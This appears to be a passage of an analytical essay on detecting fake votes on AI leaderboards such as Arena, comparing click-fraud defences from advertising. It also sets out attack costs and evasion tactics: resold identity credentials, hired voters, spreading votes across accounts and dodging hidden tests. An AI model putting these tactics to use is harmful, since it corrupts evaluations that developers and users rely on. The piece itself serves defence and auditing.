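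An iris scan can stop a person from registering twice, but not from selling the resulting credential. In May 2023 TechCrunch reported on a black market in China where sellers offered World credentials, obtained from people in poorer countries, for $30 or less. World has since added a check that compares the user's face with the photograph taken at registration. This makes a sold credential less useful, because the original person has to be present whenever a site asks for the check. That person can still rent out their identity by appearing on request, or let an AI agent act under it after they pass the check.

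Even with resale, requiring a credential and strictly limiting interactions per person would raise the cost of an attack considerably. With a limit of 10 interactions per person, an attacker would need 4,500 credentials, which would cost $135,000 at $30 each. With a limit of 1,000, the attacker would need only 45, costing $1,350. A leaderboard would therefore gain little from proof of personhood if it still let each person vote as often as they liked. Renting a credential briefly could also cost much less than $30.

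### Hired people pass every test

None of these barriers stops people who are paid to vote a certain way, because they have their own phones, faces and browsers, and each may have only one account. The researchers who proposed the cost formula acknowledge that it is close to impossible to stop an attacker who can hire enough people.

Wages would then be the main expense. If each interaction took one minute, 45,000 would take 750 hours and cost $11,250 at $15 an hour or $1,500 at $2 an hour. For a new model that needed 3,500 interactions, the work would take about 58 hours and cost $875 or about $117 at the same rates. The organiser would also need to give the workers a way to recognise the target model, and any of them could report the scheme. A site could encourage reports by rewarding evidence of paid voting, and the reward could exceed a worker's wages.

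### Every barrier changes who votes

A barrier can also change the ranking by keeping honest people away. Some visitors use a VPN at work, live where World doesn't operate, or won't give a phone number. Data-protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop scanning irises there in 2024. The researchers who recommend logins for Arena also warn that people who log in may behave differently once they no longer feel anonymous. Someone with a medical question, for example, might not ask it from an account in their own name.

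A small change in who votes can matter as much as an attack. Suppose a fifth of voters refuse to log in and prefer model B to model A 60% of the time, while the others prefer A 52% of the time. When everyone votes, B wins 50.4% of battles and leads by about 3 points. If the site requires a login, A leads by about 14 points, twice the gap between first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in November. The lead changes without any false votes, and the new ranking accurately reflects the remaining voters' preferences.

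An operator can check for this before imposing a barrier on everyone. It can show the barrier to a random half of visitors for a few weeks and compare the two groups' languages, subjects and choices. If the rankings differ, the barrier may have kept out false voters, honest ones or both. The operator would then have to check which votes disappeared before choosing a ranking to publish.

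## Which methods from advertising work for votes?

Some false voters will pay for accounts and pass the checks, as fraudsters do in advertising. Researchers have proposed exposing fake clicks through hidden tests, unusual profits, what other companies know about a user, and outside audits. Hidden tests and audits look the most useful for votes. Screening for profits looks the least useful, because a false voter doesn't have to gain more from each account than an honest voter does. Most of this is inference, because researchers have tried only hidden tests as a check on people comparing AI answers, and those people were paid raters.

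### Ads that nobody should want to click

Haddadi (2010), in *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads*, proposed mixing a few deliberately unappealing ads with ordinary ones. A bluff ad has either text that doesn't suit its audience or sensible text that the network shows to random people. Real users should rarely click on these ads, but a bot that clicks on everything will. The network flags visitors who click on too many bluff ads and never charges anyone for those clicks.

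Haddadi's own test was tiny. Over three weeks on Google's search pages, an ad for travel in Asia got 2 clicks from 264 views, and an ad with the same targeting but text about internet routing got none from 140. Even if people had been equally likely to click either ad, the second would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting no clicks. Haddadi also chose search pages to avoid bots, so there was no fraud to detect. Much better evidence comes from Dave and colleagues, who ran their random-word ads two years later and judged every click they investigated on the reputable networks to be invalid.

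Another kind of bait targets malware that records when a device's owner clicks on ads and then produces fake clicks with similar timing, which look human. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) had the ad network plant extra clicks in the user's browser at fixed intervals. The network ignores these clicks, but if the same timing appears again, a program has probably copied it.

To test this, the researchers recorded 217 million ad clicks on a university network and exposed nearly 10,000 malicious programs to some of those clicks in a laboratory. With 12 weeks of data, the planted clicks helped to catch 89% to 97% of the fake ones, while the system wrongly flagged at most 40 honest clicks per million. With one week of data, it caught only 51% to 66% of the fake clicks from programs that made at most four a day. The method also works less well on programs that click at random times, because they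 don't copy other clicks.

### Battles with a known better answer

A voting site could test voters with battles in which one answer is clearly better. Companies that pay raters already use such checks, which they call gold or golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a golden question needs a nearly certain answer and the same format as the ordinary questions. They used a reward model to find suitable pairs in existing preference data, then tried them on paid raters recruited through Prolific. The pairs were better than standard attention checks at revealing how raters were behaving.

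Their mathematical model also suggests that companies need many of these hidden questions. It assumes that raters decide how hard to work after learning how the company will check them and when it will pay a bonus. Under that assumption, the company's loss from not seeing their effort shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 would cut the loss by a little more than half.

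Arena can't prepare questions this way, because visitors write their own prompts. It could have a model write a deliberately bad answer to a visitor's prompt and leave the resulting vote out of the ranking. That would catch people who click at random, since they would choose the bad answer about half the time. A false voter who judges most battles honestly and lies only about the target model would still go undetected.

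To catch that voter, the site could insert an obvious mistake into the target model's answer without changing its style. Suppose honest voters choose the flawed answer 10% of the time, while false voters recognise the style and choose it 95% of the time. If the site gave each voter three such tests and flagged anyone who chose the flawed answer every time, it would flag about 86% of false voters and 0.1% of honest ones. With 100 false voters among 10,000 people, about nine in ten of those flagged would be false voters.

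Few accounts would see three such tests, because the average visitor casts only three or four votes. But the site could still pool the results to estimate the amount of false voting without identifying anyone. If 10% of voters were false, the flawed answers would win 18.5% of the time instead of 10%, and a few hundred tests would be enough to detect the difference. If only 1% were false, the flawed answers' win rate would rise by less than one percentage point. To detect that, the site would need about 10,000 tests, plus as many flawed answers from other models for comparison.

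These calculations are untested. An attacker who expected the tests could evade them by abstaining whenever the target's answer was clearly worse. An AI model could identify those cases with little compute, and the attacker would lose few useful votes.

People can also work together to identify hidden test questions. On paid platforms, the same ones come up repeatedly because each company has a limited supply. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) presents a browser add-on that lets workers find these questions by sharing information. It worked even when the company randomised its questions or generated them automatically. In the study, workers spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so the quality of their work improved overall. False voters wouldn't have the same reason to take care with the other questions.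 New tests based on each visitor's own prompt would be harder to share than a fixed set.

Honest voters can fail these tests too. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and has an interest in criticising free voting, says Arena's voters reward incorrect mathematics when an answer looks confident. A site should therefore use only mistakes that it knows most honest visitors notice, and keep checking that they still do. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes on models that stayed the same for months, attributes changes in the verdicts to voters becoming stricter. It notes that voters can mark both answers as bad, and stricter voters might do so where earlier ones would have chosen the better answer.

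The site would also give wrong answers to people who might rely on them, so it would have to correct each one after the vote and avoid subjects such as medicine.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes publishing a slightly wrong ranking to expose voters who copy it, which is the closest tested counterpart to Nagaraja and Shah's planted clicks. The method worked in simulation, but near the top of the leaderboard it would need errors too large for the ranking to remain useful.

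### Looking for unusual profits

Click fraud has to pay better than honest publishing to be worth the risk of getting caught. *ViceROI* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013) describes a filter based on this idea. Fraudsters can change how their bots behave, but if they give up the extra profit they have little reason to cheat. An ad network can't see a publisher's costs, so the filter uses revenue per user instead of profit.

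The filter adds up how much each user's clicks earn for each publisher and takes the logarithm, which makes publishers of different sizes easier to compare. It then sorts each publisher's users by this value, records the values at 100 evenly spaced points in this ranking, and compares them with the averages for publishers known to be honest. If the total difference is too large, the network flags the publisher and stops charging for clicks from users in the abnormal part of the range.

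On three weeks of clicks from a large ad network, the filter caught 23.6% of the known fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The network already had nearly a hundred filters, and this one caught more clicks than about 98% of them. The researchers and the network then investigated about a hundred websites linked to the flagged publishers and found at least six kinds of fraud, including one the network hadn't seen before. Nagaraja and Shah got a less favourable result when they tried the method on their own data. It caught 60% of the fake clicks in the hardest test but also flagged 10% of the honest ones.

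A leaderboard could look for models whose gains come from unusually few accounts. None of the researchers who simulated attacks on Arena tested this. One simulation moved a model from second to first place. An attacker doing this with 45 accounts would submit 1,000 prompts from each and cast about 15 votes per account for the model, which would make those accounts stand out from ordinary visitors' accounts. If the attacker spread the same prompts and votes across 4,500 accounts, most would never vote for the model, and the pattern would disappear.

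Fraudsters can also hide from the advertising filter by spreading their clicks over more computers, but this costs them far more than it costs a false voter to spread votes over more accounts. In a simulation, a botnet had to grow to about 100 times its original size to escape detection. Its costs would rise in proportion while its revenue stayed the same, which could reduce the profit by up to 99%. For a false voter with US phone numbers, using 4,500 accounts instead of 45 would only about triple the estimated cost of the attack on first place.

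The idea also fits votes poorly because a bettor or developer who fakes votes profits from the final rank, however little each account contributed to it. In advertising, high earnings per user can reveal fraud because a publisher earns a little from every click.

Honest votes would also hide the pattern. The advertising filter stopped flagging a publisher once more than about half of its traffic was honest, and the false votes in the simulation were only a small share of the target's total. An operator would have to examine smaller groups of votes, such as those from accounts opened in the same week.

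### Letting someone vouch for the user

*Combating Click Fraud via Premium Clicks* (Juels, Stamm and Jakobsson, 2007) proposed identifying good clicks, whereas most filters try to identify bad ones. A company that knows a user, such as a shop where the person has spent at least $50, stores a digital coupon in the user's browser. When the user clicks on an ad, the browser sends the coupon to the ad network. The network checks that the coupon is genuine and that nobody has used it too often, then charges the advertiser more for the click.

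Marking good users has an advantage over marking bad ones. A fraudster can delete a file that identifies a browser as suspicious, but deleting a coupon only makes the fraudster's clicks less valuable. Coupons are easier to copy than to forge, so the limit on their use matters. Malware on a trusted person's computer can use the coupon, but only up to that limit.

Juels and colleagues built a prototype with four simulated websites but didn't test it against fraudsters. Haddadi wrote in 2010 that nobody had used the method on a large scale, because advertisers and publishers would have to trust one another. Haddadi also warned that a botnet could send copies of valid coupons through many publishers, forcing the network to reject either the copies or the real customer.

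A leaderboard could accept similar coupons. If each coupon required $50 of shopping and allowed 10 interactions, an attacker would have to spend $225,000 to get the 4,500 coupons needed for the attack on first place, although they could keep or resell the goods. But a coupon shows only that a user has behaved like a real customer. A developer's employee could easily have one and still vote dishonestly.

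The site could also choose a panel of trusted voters and check who they are. This gives it more control over their qualifications and incentives, but makes the results less typical of ordinary use. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated generated text very differently than schoolteachers did. Both groups might be honest, so the site would have to decide whose preferences the ranking should represent.

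A panel would need many votes to settle the order of the top models. For two models 20 points apart, the expected lead would exceed the margin of error after about 1,200 direct comparisons. For models 7 points apart, like the top two in November, that would take about 9,500 comparisons, or some 630 hours of work at four minutes each. A panel is probably more useful for checking the public vote than for replacing it. If a model does far better with the public than with the panel, the site has a reason to investigate, although the two groups may just have different tastes.

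Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking voters' reputations and asking voters to explain their choices. Having to explain might discourage careless voters and give the site more evidence, but a language model can now write a plausible explanation for any vote.

### Clicks can lead to sales

Advertisers can check clicks against what visitors do next. Dave and colleagues suggested treating a purchase or newsletter sign-up as proof that a visitor had meant to click. An advertiser can also agree to pay only for such actions. Tuzhilin wrote in his report on Google, which Search Engine Watch reproduced, that this suits advertisers better than paying per click because these actions are a better sign that their ads are working.

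Fraudsters can fake actions that cost them little or nothing, such as submitting a form. In their work on profit screening, Dave, Guha and Zhang published a nonsense form that asked for details such as an "eyelid email". In 26 days, 734 users submitted it. More than half of the submissions came through two websites that used the ZeroAccess botnet, whose software waited 60 to 160 seconds, then submitted the form blank. The researchers recommended counting only purchases of some value, because faking those would cost the fraudster money.

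A preference has no comparable outcome. If someone votes for one of two poems, nothing that happens later can prove that they liked it better. Developers also can't judge paid raters by how well the finished chatbot works, because its training data comes from many people and from other AI models. A site could check whether voters later choose the same model for ordinary chats, but this is weak evidence, and an attacker could easily fake it if chats are free.

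### A few hundred votes can decide a rank

Advertising filters have far more data to work with than vote filters do. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) reports that a mid-sized ad-buying company processed more than 30 billion ad views a day. Arena's text leaderboard had a total of 9.2 million votes in November 2026.

This makes a filter's mistakes more serious for a leaderboard. The ad network that tested profit screening was willing to give up 0.5% of its valid clicks, which amounted to a small discount for advertisers. On Arena's text leaderboard, 0.5% of the votes would be 46,000, about 66 times the number of false votes that changed first place in the simulation. If most of the discarded valid votes came from one model's supporters, the filter could distort the ranking more than the attack would.

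Missed fraud also affects ads and votes differently. If fake clicks cost about the same, an ad network that catches 90% of them prevents roughly 90% of the loss. But a leaderboard that removes 90% of 7,000 fake votes still has 700 left, which could be enough to put the wrong model first.

### Votes are easier to take back

A leaderboard can discard doubtful votes on weaker evidence than an ad network might need to withhold a publisher's pay, because it can recalculate its scores at any time and doesn't owe anyone a refund. This holds only if honest voters with minority preferences keep their influence.

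A site can also wait for better evidence. Nagaraja and Shah caught far more of the hardest attacks with 12 weeks of data than with one week. Votes may not show a similar improvement, but a site could mark new scores as provisional and check the votes again three months later. This would be too late for some bets and training runs.

### Who checks the company that counts?

Haddadi points out that an ad network may earn money from each fake click it misses. In *Click Fraud* (2008), Wilbur and Zhu used game theory to show that fraud can lower or raise a search engine's revenue overall. Revenue falls when advertisers compete strongly for a keyword, because they bid less to protect themselves, but when competition is weak, fraud may transfer money from the winning advertiser to the search engine.

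Wilbur and Zhu concluded that the industry would benefit from a neutral outside auditor of search engines' fraud detection. Juels and colleagues proposed an auditor for their coupons, because a network that earns more from trusted clicks might approve too many. The auditor's pay wouldn't depend on the number of clicks. It would receive each coupon at the same time as the network, so it could do its own count if someone disputed the network's figures.

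Arena doesn't earn a fee for each vote, but it sells services to the companies it ranks. An auditor could receive a copy of every vote before Arena filtered any out, with a code in place of each voter's identity. The auditor could check whether the filters treated all developers alike and whether groups of accounts were voting together. It could also cast secret test votes to measure what share of them Arena detects. Unlike the Media Rating Council's audits, this audit should also cover what happens after detection, including the published ranking.

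Singh and colleagues have come closest to such an audit so far, combining public battle records with data that Arena had shared with Cohere. They found private testing and unequal access, but they didn't investigate false votes. They did warn that Arena tells developers when a test begins and what their model's code name is, which could help a developer cheat. An auditor with access to the accounts behind the votes could check whether new accounts started supporting a model soon after its developer received that information.

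Arena needs an auditor more than an ad network does, because the victims of false votes have less evidence. An advertiser has a reason to complain about fake clicks because it pays for them, and it can support the complaint with some records of visits to its own website. A developer whose model has dropped in the rankings can see the prompts the model answered and any battles Arena shares, but it can't tell which votes came from the same person.
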